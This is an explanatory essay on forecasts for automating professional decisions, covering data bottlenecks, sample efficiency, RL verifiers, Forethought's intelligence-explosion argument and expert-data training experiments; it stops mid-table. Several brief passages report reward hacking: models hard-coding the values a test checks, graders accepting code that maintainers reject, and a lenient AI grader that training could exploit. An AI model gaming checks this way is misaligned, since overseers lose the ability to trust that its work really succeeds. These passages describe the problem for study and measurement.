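# Short timelines for automating professional decisions, and how fast AI capability rises within a year

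## What is being predicted, and how models learn a profession

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Since 2025, some researchers and executives at AI companies have offered short timelines for automating the office work of lawyers, accountants, doctors, bankers and other professionals. A common argument for these short timelines is that existing methods could teach a model these professions, and that developers mainly lack the training examples.

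Sholto Douglas works on training methods at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, he argued that developers could automate white-collar work with current algorithms, even if research on new ones stalled, as long as they had enough data of the right kinds. He did not expect a stall, so he meant this as a minimum. He also thought the expense would be trivial compared with the salaries employers pay for such work. His colleague Trenton Bricken estimated that automating it would take five years, even if developers had to spoon-feed the model every task separately. Douglas thought a "drop-in white collar worker", roughly a system that an employer could set to work like a new hire, was very likely within two years, by May 2027, and close to certain within five.

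Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the Financial Times a firmer date in February 2026. Discussing the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, he predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*). That puts the deadline between February and August 2027. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) keeps "most" in its text, but its headline refers to "all white-collar work".

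Suleyman has restated the forecast twice since. In June 2026 an interviewer read the sentence back to him in The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, and he replied that he had said tasks and had never meant jobs. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, reported this as backtracking. The original sentence does contain the word "tasks", but a list of occupations followed by "fully automated" suggests whole jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reports that on 7 December 2026 Suleyman said models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. This version has a looser window and predicts better-than-human performance rather than full automation.

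### The claims inside the forecast

The argument for a short timeline conflates three claims: that missing data is the main remaining barrier, that models learn fast once they have the data, and that professional decisions will be automated soon. Some of these claims can be true even if others are false.

A data barrier is anything that keeps a developer from the examples or feedback needed to train a model for a job. The barrier may be cost, secrecy, law or the lack of any record. For example, a bank's loan files are confidential, and a loan officer may never have recorded why they distrusted an applicant. When Patel asked Douglas what sort of data he had in mind, Douglas talked about training on "every screen in America", meaning recordings of people doing their jobs, and on outcomes that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it.

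Douglas suspected that if Patel could build a feedback loop for his own podcast work, "the models would get incredible at whatever you wanted them to do". Learning fast can mean learning from few examples, which researchers call sample efficiency, or learning in few weeks. Douglas conceded in the same conversation that nobody had evidence of models matching people at sample efficiency. A short timeline requires only that models learn in few weeks, which they can do without matching people's sample efficiency because a developer can run a great many practice attempts at once. Every copy of the model also gains the skill, so, as Patel pointed out, the developer can spread the cost of teaching it across all of them, which a bank can't do with a trainee.

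For the date to be right, the barrier must also fall in time. If banks refused to share their loan files for ten years, data would be the main barrier and learning might well be fast once they released them, but a forecast of 2027 for lending would still be wrong. Conversely, Angelo reports that Suleyman pointed to the growth in computing power, so his date could be right even if Douglas is mistaken about data.

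### What a lender does

Much of the disagreement over these forecasts is about what exactly AI will do. One example that helps clarify this is a bank loan officer handling a bakery's request for $200,000 to fit out a second shop.

The officer enters three years of accounts into a spreadsheet, chases a missing tax return, works out whether the bakery's cash would cover the repayments, visits the shop, writes a memo, negotiates terms, and monitors the account afterwards. Each of these is a task, and the job is all of them together, plus whatever else the bank expects of the officer. If software takes over tasks that fill 60% of the officer's hours, the remaining 40% still needs a person, and one officer can handle two and a half times as many applications (1 divided by 0.4). The bank might then employ fewer officers or make more loans. The share of tasks automated does not determine which,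 because that depends on how many bakeries want to borrow and what the bank does with the hours it saves.

Pathless Path's *Why is everyone in AI talking about the end of work?* (2025) describes how its author once earned a consultant's pay for sitting in on video interviews and taking verbatim notes. AI now takes the notes, and the consultants spend more of the interview listening. Suleyman similarly said in The Verge's interview that automating tasks would free people for the parts of their work that call for judgement.

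A deliverable is a finished piece of work, in this case the credit memo. Suppose the memo shows that the bakery has $75,000 a year available to meet repayments of $50,000, a ratio of 1.5. Another officer can check the arithmetic and whether the memo covers the lease, the competition and the owner's other debts. Whether to lend is a professional decision, meaning a choice made under uncertainty for a client, patient or employer, for which someone is answerable. Say the bank makes $20,000 over the life of the loan if the bakery repays and loses $100,000 if it fails. If p is the chance of failure, lending is profitable on average only when 20,000 × (1 − p) is greater than 100,000 × p, so p must be below one in six, or about 17%. The memo could be accurate and complete whether the true chance is 10% or 25%, so someone has to judge which is closer and answer for that judgment if the loan goes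 bad.

Suleyman's statements on this have shifted. In June he left the judgement to people. In December, according to Lichtenberg, he expected models to become "decision makers with great judgment and taste". He gave no separate date for that, and the 2027 to 2028 window applied to knowledge-work tasks.

Being able to do the work is also different from being allowed or hired to do it. A model might judge the bakery's prospects better than any officer at the bank while the bank's rules still require a named employee to sign the approval. The bank might drop that rule and still not buy the system, because connecting it to the bank's old software costs too much or because the bakery's owner wants to deal with a person. Suleyman's February statement combined ability with use. "Human-level performance" describes what a model can do, and "fully automated" describes what employers have let it do.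 His December wording covers only ability, and such a forecast could come true in a year when hardly any lender had changed how it works. Douglas's "drop-in" worker is somewhere between the two, since the term describes a system ready for hire, whether or not anyone hires it.

### How a model acquires a skill

Training a language model for a profession goes through three stages, and each needs a different kind of data.

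Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous quantity of text and at every point predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. On Patel's podcast, Bricken used a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens as an illustration. The model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and the training program computes a penalty from the probability given to the token that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and about 0.7 for 50%. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Bricken calls the training signal dense because every token supplies some of it. A model can learn about lending in pretraining from public sources such as accounting textbooks, specimen loan agreements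 and court judgments about defaults, but not from a bank's private files.

The next stage is imitation of expert examples, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. The calculation is the same as before, but the text now consists of tasks paired with good answers, such as a few thousand loan applications, each with the memo an experienced officer wrote. Douglas called such examples among the best things a developer could have, since they too give a signal at every token, but experts' time is expensive. Imitation also pulls the model toward the experts' bad habits. Suleyman raised a related worry in The Verge's interview when he explained why Microsoft had not trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on rival systems' outputs. He said that a model that copies a stronger one may catch up quickly, but that it is unclear whether it could then surpass the model it copied.

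Reinforcement learning (RL) does not have that limit built in. The model attempts a task, and a verifier (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the attempt succeeded. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, as long as the verifier can distinguish good results from bad ones. This training often takes place in an RL environment, which simulates a workplace or task. An environment for the loan officer's job might contain an inbox, a folder of accounts, a spreadsheet program and the bank's lending policy. Suleyman described Microsoft's stack of such environments as a way to "hill climb against any objective that we choose", which means improving a model step by step on whatever measure the company picks.

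The drawback is that feedback is sparse. A model may take hundreds of steps and get back one verdict at the end. It must also succeed now and then, or there is nothing to reinforce. If it completes a task 1% of the time, 64 attempts give it about a 47% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, the same 64 attempts give it less than a 1% chance. Pretraining and imitation therefore come first, to make the model good enough that some attempts work. Douglas described the developer's choice as whether to pay experts to break a task into steps and grade each one, or to pay for more computing and let the model keep trying until it reaches the final reward.

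How well this works then depends on the verifier. For language models, developers first used people's preferences between pairs of answers, but Douglas considers people rather bad judges of which answer is better, partly because they favour length. He says training worked once developers used a cleaner signal, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. Models can still cheat on these checks, and he described some that found out what a test was checking and wrote the expected values straight into their code.

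A credit memo has no single right answer, so a developer who wants to train a model to write memos needs a rubric, which is an expert's list of grading criteria. A lending expert might award four points for recalculating cash flow from the tax returns instead of trusting the owner's figures, three for noticing that one café chain buys 40% of the bakery's bread, two for checking when the lease ends, and one for clear writing. A grader, usually another model, scores each attempt against the rubric. If one memo scores nine and another four, training shifts the model toward what it did in the first.

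That rewards a good deliverable. The obvious verifier for the decision itself is whether the bakery repays, which takes years to learn. A developer with access to old files can avoid the delay by having the model decide on past applications and scoring its decisions against what happened. But the files hold outcomes only for the loans the bank made. Nobody knows how the applicants the bank refused would have fared, which is a data barrier of the "no record exists" kind.

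Douglas thinks long tasks can be easier to judge than short ones. For example, it is simple to check whether a system made money on the internet, even though doing so takes a whole hierarchy of skills. He thinks training on recordings of ordinary office work would make a model capable enough for end results like that to serve as the reward, while a developer with only today's internet to train on would have to design quite different exercises.

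### What a median forecast means

Careful forecasters give probabilities for a range of dates instead of a single date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI will prepare complete business-loan files to a professional standard by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029, 75% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2040. The median is then the end of 2029, and the 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2040. This range extends two years before the median and eleven years after it. Lopsided ranges are natural for a milestone that might be close, because it cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

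A group's median is usually the middle one of its members' individual medians. The gap between the earliest and latest of those medians does not show how unsure any one member is.

Neither Douglas nor Suleyman gave numbers of this kind. Douglas called a drop-in worker "very likely" within two years, which implies a median before May 2027 if "very likely" means better than even odds. Suleyman said "12 to 18 months" without attaching a probability to either end. His December version comes closer, with better than even odds for 2027 and close to 100% for 2028.

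A forecaster's median can also move just because the milestone has not arrived. Suppose the end of 2029 passes and no system can prepare the loan files. The imaginary forecaster had put half the probability after that date, with half of that falling before the end of 2033, so the new median is the end of 2033. The median has moved four years later, although the forecaster's view of how AI develops has not changed. This does not show that the original forecast was bad, because a forecaster whose medians are well judged should see about half of all milestones arrive after the median date.

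## The theoretical case that data is the last barrier, and the case against

Douglas's route to a short timeline is to gather enough data on office work to train today's models on all of it. Others who expect rapid automation doubt that anyone could gather that much data, and instead expect AI itself to discover a better way of learning. The most detailed version of this argument is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

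### Forethought's argument

Forethought agrees that current methods need too much data to automate the whole economy quickly, and it distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer lacks quantity when it needs more of what it already has, such as another 10,000 credit memos of the usual standard. It lacks quality when its examples show the right skill performed badly, as a trainee's memos might. It lacks coverage when its examples leave out a skill. Forethought's example is a collection of finished Excel financial models with no record of how anyone built them.

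Forethought imagines developers getting round these shortages by scaling up training until AI matches people at AI research. These AIs then improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre, using roughly the same stock of chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, and dates its start to the point where a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. After the explosion, the resulting AIs learn the jobs in the rest of the economy.

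Data could also run short during the explosion. Forethought thinks there will be enough of it, because software progress reduces the computing and data needed for the same ability, and because researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. But it expects two delays. First, today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind them, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and codebases. No such material will exist for a replacement that AIs invent, so they will at first be worse at using it. Second, once training examples are better than the best human work, AIs can no longer improve them by hiring experts or copying good software, and will have to construct examples better than any that exist.

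Forethought would be surprised if these delays more than doubled the length of the explosion, and it thinks progress would still accelerate. In an example from its footnotes, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster. This depends on data problems lengthening each step by about the same percentage. If the second step took six times as long, both would last six months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought's reason to expect a constant percentage is that every new technique arrives without a body of human writing about it, but Forethought has no measurements to confirm this.

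The explosion matters for lawyers and bankers because Forethought expects it to produce a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person. A learning method can work in a new field even when a model trained with it does not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the DeepMind method that produced a superhuman chess player, also produced a superhuman Go player. The transformer was built for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. So even if a model trained on coding generalised badly to lending, the same method might teach another model lending.

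AlphaZero is the weaker example. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner, so success at both shows only that a method transfers between very similar learning problems. Human learning is better evidence, since people can learn skills such as accounting that are unlike anything in the environment where they evolved. But that ability evolved through a very long period of testing in the real world. Forethought replies that developers have an advantage over evolution because they can aim for transfer and measure it. They could develop a method on coding and mathematics, try it on specialised accounting software, World of Warcraft and old government IT systems, and revise it until it worked on all of them. A few real-world tasks would be a further check.

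The new method would still need examples of each job. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. That would provide about 333 years of experience, or roughly eight full careers. This should be enough for a learner as efficient as a person to learn most of what a loan officer does. To learn skills specific to one position, the AI would have to shadow the person in that position, which would take longer.

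But 333 years of experience gathered in parallel differs from one very long career. After four months, the recordings would show thousands of loan decisions but almost no defaults, because no loan in them would be more than four months old. A model could learn from them how officers decide, but much less about which decisions were right. Old loan files would supply only part of the missing information.

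Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It considers the larger uncertainty to be that firms might refuse to share their data, but it expects competition to eventually push most of them to share it.

This forecast is conditional and gives no date for the explosion. Forethought did not focus on how AI gets good enough at research to start one, and it thinks data shortages could significantly delay that stage. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the explosion is over by the end of 2028 and, if it is, a 50% chance that most office work is automated within a year. This route then supports only a 20% chance of automation by the end of 2029. Douglas's claim needs no explosion and no new algorithm, so he could be right even if AI research never takes off. Forethought could still be right if gathering data for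 every job with current methods proves too expensive.

### How much less data people need

Patel disputed Douglas's claim on his podcast in 2025, and in June 2026 he set out the data problem at length in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood, and 200 trillion is a million times. Forethought puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude, so the two sides agree about its size.

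They agree less on what it means. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most such comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent almost two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize them by sight. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the main visual cues were all hidden at once. Much of people's speed at new tasks evidently comes from what they already know.

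Patel has several answers. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, too little to store anything like the weights of a trained model, so evolution can't have done the equivalent of pretraining. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than his estimate and are just as intelligent. His best answer for professional work concerns learners who already have a background. An educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while a pretrained model needs examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill. In lending, the relevant comparison is likewise between a graduate who joins a bank and a model that has already read the internet.

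Some researchers hope that sheer size will close the gap, since larger models learn more from each token. Patel replies with a formula that describes how a language model's average prediction penalty, or loss, depends on its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. The middle term is the loss from the model being too small, and the last term is the loss from having too little data. Because the terms are added, a larger model can shrink the middle term toward zero but can't reduce the last one.

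The computation required is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed amount of computation, raising N by 1% and cutting D by 1% leaves the loss unchanged, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The size term is then β/α times the data term, and their sum is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to fill the whole of that total without making the loss any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough, then B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which rearranges to:

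D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These values give 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, so an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. Realistic increases in model size would have a smaller effect. He puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. By the same formula, a model twenty times larger, with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, would need only about 4.5 times less data.

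The figure of 8.5 applies to a model whose size and data are in the balance that takes the least training compute. Developers make today's leading models smaller than that so that they are cheap to run. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel wrote with the student Jerry Han, says these models may be overtrained by up to 100 times. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter as in the balanced model, the formula gives a data saving of about 200 times for unlimited size. That is much more than Patel's figure, but people would still be between 250 and 5,000 times more efficient, so his conclusion that making current models bigger won't give them human sample efficiency still holds. However, the formula doesn't cover different learning methods, and Forethought's argument depends on one.

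Patel grants that inefficient training can still be worth the money. If a developer spends $50 million teaching a model to assess small-business loans and the model uses that skill in a billion sessions, the teaching costs five cents a session. Douglas said in 2025 that models a thousand times less efficient than people at learning would still change a great deal once companies deployed them widely. Patel's figures don't count against that claim for common tasks, but they do for work that regularly involves situations nobody trained the model for. Patel thinks the amount of such work varies greatly from job to job.

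### Whether AI would find a better learning method

People show that a more efficient way of learning exists, but that doesn't tell us how long AI researchers would take to find one. Progress so far is not especially encouraging. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of each year's model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while six years of better model designs and training settings cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

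Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that what people call algorithmic progress includes improvements in data. Anyone who forecasts by extending the trend may therefore attribute it to cleverer methods when much of the gain came from cleaner text. Forethought considers this quite plausible.

The experiment is limited evidence about learning methods. It measured savings in computing rather than data. Its largest runs used about 30,000 times less computing than GPT-3 did in 2020, and Patel and Han warn that some innovations matter mainly because they make large training runs possible. The data improvements were mostly better ways of filtering web pages. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could do that kind of work by trial and error. If so, progress could accelerate suddenly even if past progress came through data.

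Scale is a more serious problem for Forethought's argument. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older network design, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the computing used in training. It concludes that progress at small scale has been far slower than researchers had assumed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that cuts the computing needed by a factor of two in a tiny experiment and by a factor of 1,000 in a very large one. AIs that searched for a new learning method through thousands of small experiments could miss such an algorithm.

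During a software explosion, by definition, the supply of computing hardly grows. Forethought accepts that progress might then be half as fast, and that this could very plausibly prevent the explosion. It classes the problem as a shortage of computing rather than data. It had examined computing shortages more generally in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and was not convinced that they would be decisive. The classification makes no difference for predicting when AI will do a lawyer's work, because if the explosion fails for lack of chips, the efficient learning method doesn't arrive on Forethought's schedule.

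### Work that nobody can rehearse

A model that needs many attempts can learn only where many attempts are possible. Patel developed this point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from 2026, where he asks why AI had improved so slowly at operating ordinary websites and office software, even though the results are easy to verify. An online order, for example, either goes through or doesn't. His explanation is that a field must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can repeat the same task many times, cheaply and from the same starting point.

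Coding suits this kind of training because a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same program with a feature missing, then reinforce whatever the successful copies did. A developer can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Developers can instead build imitations of common websites and office programs for models to practise on. This takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects coding models to do it before long.

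He sees no such remedy for winning court cases, building a business or getting a candidate elected. Each attempt takes months or years, the world has changed by the time it ends, and nobody can rerun it with one move different to see which moves worked.

Professional decisions differ a good deal in this respect. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the bakery's loan file and compare their memos. It can also test the copies' lending decisions on old loans, because a borrower's ability to repay doesn't depend much on which officer approved the loan. Many diagnoses can be tested in the same way, since the patient has the same disease whoever reads the scan. A closing speech to a jury is harder to test, because the transcript shows only how the jurors responded to the speech they heard, not how they would have responded to another. Patel's objection is therefore weaker for decisions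 that amount to predicting a fixed outcome than for those where other people react to what the professional does.

Forethought would answer that a learner as efficient as a person doesn't need a thousand attempts. Barristers, for example, learn from the cases they happen to get. Patel agrees that such sample efficiency would solve the problem, and he thinks the AI companies plan to get it by automating AI research first. But he disputes that more practice in simulated workplaces will be enough without it.

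Another possible way out is to let models learn after release. AI companies hope that a model can learn a job without any change to its weights by keeping months of work in its context window, the text it can consult during a session. Patel doubts that the window can be extended far enough. One version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 320 kilobytes for every token it reads in a session, whereas in training it retained, on average, less than a tenth of a bit per token. What a model picks up in a session is therefore rich but takes too much memory to accumulate for years. The weights store information far more compactly, but changing them usefully takes enormous amounts of data. The coding tool Cursor does improve its autocomplete model from live use, but the model learns only which suggestions users accept, from more than 400 million requests a day, far more than a single bank branch could supply.

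Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job, therefore requires sample efficiency too. Patel describes two techniques that might help:

- On-policy self-distillation starts from a model that has worked through a long session and knows what happened in it. The developer trains the original model to make the predictions that this experienced version would make. The method gives a signal at every token and needs no verifier.
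- "Dreaming", which he calls much more speculative, would have a model build its own simulation of a workplace and practise there. A system called EfficientZero did this for Atari games. After two hours of real play it would probably beat a human novice, because it had played dozens of imagined games for every real step.

He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, be rated good or bad, and learn from the week's work if the rating was good. That could work well for credit memos, which a reader can judge within the week. It would help less with lending decisions. A manager can't know at the end of the week whether a borrower will default in year three, so a model trained on such ratings would learn which decisions managers like.

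In 2025 Patel compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that developers could use good examples, better notes and specialised training to get much further than Patel allowed. His post also quotes Greenblatt, who thought that people learn on the job by something like reinforcement learning, in which they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Greenblatt thought AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but was improving at both. If these are differences of degree, researchers can track them from one model to the next, and the gap can shrink without a breakthrough.

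### Work that leaves no record

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the emphasis on sample efficiency misses a more basic problem. Even a very efficient learner needs some data, and Reed argues that for most jobs there is none. The internet has many descriptions of work and plenty of advice about it, but few records of anyone doing the work step by step. Training a model on this material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude could write about persuasively but played rather badly.

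Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed also exempts some legal, marketing and communications work, which AI companies can test on their own business. Contracts and credit memos are text too, so his objection applies less to many professional deliverables than to the meetings, phone calls and private doubts behind a decision.

Forethought's recording scheme would address this problem directly by creating the missing records. Reed's response appears in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, he suspects that developers would still need months of recordings to begin with. He also suspects that the first round of training would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would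 take longer still. Such small delays could add several years to the process. The article adds that the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

That is a much weaker claim than saying there is no data at all. It implies a delay of uncertain length rather than a permanent barrier, and Forethought's four-month figure covers only the recording. But the cameras would miss some of what professionals know, such as a loan officer's unspoken reasons for distrusting an applicant.

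Reed also argues, more tentatively, that some information doesn't exist until a market produces it. Whether customers will want the bakery's second shop depends on choices they haven't made yet, and nobody can simulate unknown preferences. An AI in a sealed data centre could plan a business in great detail, and the plan could prove wrong within a week of opening. He compares this to when he spent weeks preparing to play a complicated board game and his plan collapsed within minutes.

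This counts against Reed's main target, the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything using only what is available inside a data centre. Automating professional decisions requires less. The loan officer doesn't know what the bakery's customers will do either, so a model only has to predict about as well as the officer under the same uncertainty. That requires data on how earlier predictions turned out. Banks have some of this data, but a company that advises on mergers or election campaigns has much less, because it sees few cases and no two are alike.

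Reed's remaining worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. Automated researchers who could see only test scores might mistake a method that was good at tests for an excellent learning method. Forethought's safeguard is to develop the method on some tasks and check it on very different ones, including a few real ones. This should catch a method that has merely specialised in coding. Whether it would catch one that fails only over months of work with real clients depends on how many real tasks the developers include and how long they wait for results.

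If Reed is right, AI has to be deployed in many professions before it can do the work well. A bank could not wait for a competent AI loan officer before deciding whether to adopt one, because the AI would become good at lending only by working in banks. Slow adoption would therefore delay the AI's ability as well as its use.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Patel and Greenblatt tried to find the source of their disagreement on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. Greenblatt expects developers to train models in a huge variety of simulated situations where they must work out what is going on, learn from feedback and cope with limited resources. A model that is very good at this could then learn a particular job while doing it. He compared this to how models learn an unfamiliar codebase. He estimated that a current model can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well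 as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, though not as well as someone with two years' experience. Models from about a year and a half earlier could perhaps match a person who had spent a day on it.

Patel doubted that this would carry over to persuading a president or running Google. He said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought that someone who learns quickly would do pretty well after some time to train, practise and talk to people, because most fields are fairly shallow. Patel said that how much carries over from easily checked work to other work is "just an empirical question".

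Douglas predicted on Patel's podcast in May 2025 that reinforcement learning would generalize the way earlier language models had, which were narrow when small and became general once developers trained them on enough different material. He expected this to be "extremely obvious soon". A year later Reed wrote that he still had seen no compelling evidence of this generalization. Greenblatt answered in August that AI had improved a great deal since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to check, such as essay writing. That improvement is real, but it doesn't settle whether the training generalizes, because developers also gathered far more data over the same period, some of it for exactly that kind of work.

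A developer could run a better test by training successive models on many jobs but never on, say, insurance underwriting, and then counting how many examples each model needs to reach a competent underwriter's standard. If the number fell from 10,000 to 1,000 to 100, broad training would be producing the efficient learner that Greenblatt and Forethought expect. If it stayed near 10,000, Patel would be right that each skill needs its own supply of expert work. A falling count would also support the objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* that asking which skills will have data is the wrong question even for current models.

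Other parts of the dispute are matters of definition that no experiment will settle, such as whether a child's years of sight and touch should count as training data, or whether a better-filtered dataset is an algorithmic advance. Whether a software explosion will happen is an empirical question, but nobody can observe the answer in advance. According to Transformer, the two sides disagree mostly about timing, with one expecting the world to start changing within months of AI automating its own research and the other thinking the necessary advances could take five years, twenty or longer. Douglas's claim is easier to check now, because developers already pay professionals for examples of their work and train current models on them.

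## What training on experts' data has achieved, and what data is still withheld

AI companies buy professionals' work in bulk, and since 2025 several research teams have published results from training models on it. Most of these teams work for companies that sell such data, which gives them a reason to publish encouraging results. Their papers are still the most direct evidence on Douglas's claim, because they report scores on tasks that were not used in training.

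### From a banker's task to a training run

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks that investment bankers built for Handshake AI, which recruits professionals to create data for AI developers. In one task, a senior banker wants to propose that the defence company RTX (formerly Raytheon) buy its rival General Dynamics. A junior banker must build a spreadsheet that shows whether the purchase would raise or lower RTX's earnings per share. The request includes the main assumptions: RTX pays 20% above the market price, covers 60% of the deal with new shares and 40% with cash, and borrows most of the cash.

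Each author recreated a job they had once done at their own bank, then did the work again. In the author's spreadsheet for the RTX task, the combined company earns $9.57 billion a year and has 1,722 million shares, which comes to $5.56 a share. RTX alone earned $4.85 a share, so the purchase would raise earnings per share by about 14.5%.

The author also wrote down the steps and judgement calls behind the answer, reviewed an AI agent's attempt at the same request, and drafted a rubric to separate good attempts from bad ones. A second banker criticised all of this until both were satisfied, and two more had to accept the result. The 172 bankers involved spent more than 5,700 hours building the 100 tasks, or about 57 hours per task, while a banker needs five hours on average to do one.

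The RTX rubric has 167 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). An attempt's score is the weight of the criteria it passes, as a percentage of the total weight. One criterion with a weight of 10 requires the balance sheet to balance. Another requires the total cost of the deal to come within 5% of $122.6 billion. Another requires calculated figures to be live formulas, so that they update when a banker changes an assumption.

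An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 put the rise in earnings per share at 15.2%, close to the banker's figure. But it left out $1.8 billion of other investors' stakes in RTX's subsidiaries, so its balance sheet didn't balance, and it entered RTX's net income as a fixed number. It scored 54 out of 100. Someone who checked only the final percentage would have missed both faults.

Checking 167 criteria by hand for thousands of attempts would be impractical, so another AI model does the grading. Lau and colleagues found that its verdicts matched the bankers' agreed verdicts on 88% of 1,356 criteria. Two bankers who graded separately agreed with each other on 85%. The AI grader is somewhat lenient and passed about 19% of the criteria that the bankers had failed. A model in training could learn to exploit this leniency. The researchers saw no sign of that, but they couldn't rule it out.

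They then trained two small open models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, which have 4 billion and 32 billion weights. The researchers kept 20 randomly chosen tasks for testing, and each model attempted every task 16 times. One of their training methods compares each attempt with the average for the same task. Suppose one attempt at the RTX spreadsheet scores 32 and the other fifteen score zero. The average is 2, so training pushes the model strongly toward the attempt 30 points above average and slightly away from those 2 points below. If all sixteen score zero, the model learns nothing from the task. More than half of all attempts scored zero, and for the smaller model the researchers dropped 20 of the 80 training tasks because all attempts at the same task had received the same score.

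On the 20 unseen tasks, the smaller model went from 1% of the available points to 13%. The larger one went from 3% to 12%, or to 14% with a different training method. For the smaller model, the practice attempts took about 35 hours on one machine with eight AI chips, and the researchers estimated that the training itself took under six hours. So the learning was fast once the tasks existed. But a model that earns 13% of the points can't do a junior banker's job, and much of what it learned may have been basic, since the trained versions differed from the originals mainly in using their tools more often.

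### What the models learned

Surge AI, another supplier of expert data, ran two larger experiments. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model as a support agent for Corecraft, a fictional computer parts shop. The simulation has more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 software tools for working with them. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used questions that professionals in ten fields, including law, finance, insurance and healthcare, had written about real documents. In a typical difficult case, the answer to a benefits question depends on a footnote three pages after the table.

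| Experiment | Base model | Training tasks | Unseen tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (Lau and colleagues) | Qwen 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 1% | 13% |
| Banking (Lau and colleagues) | Qwen 3 32B | 80 | 20 | 3% | 12–14% |
| Customer support (Mehta and colleagues) | GLM 4.6 | 1,000 | 150 | 25.4% | 36.8% |
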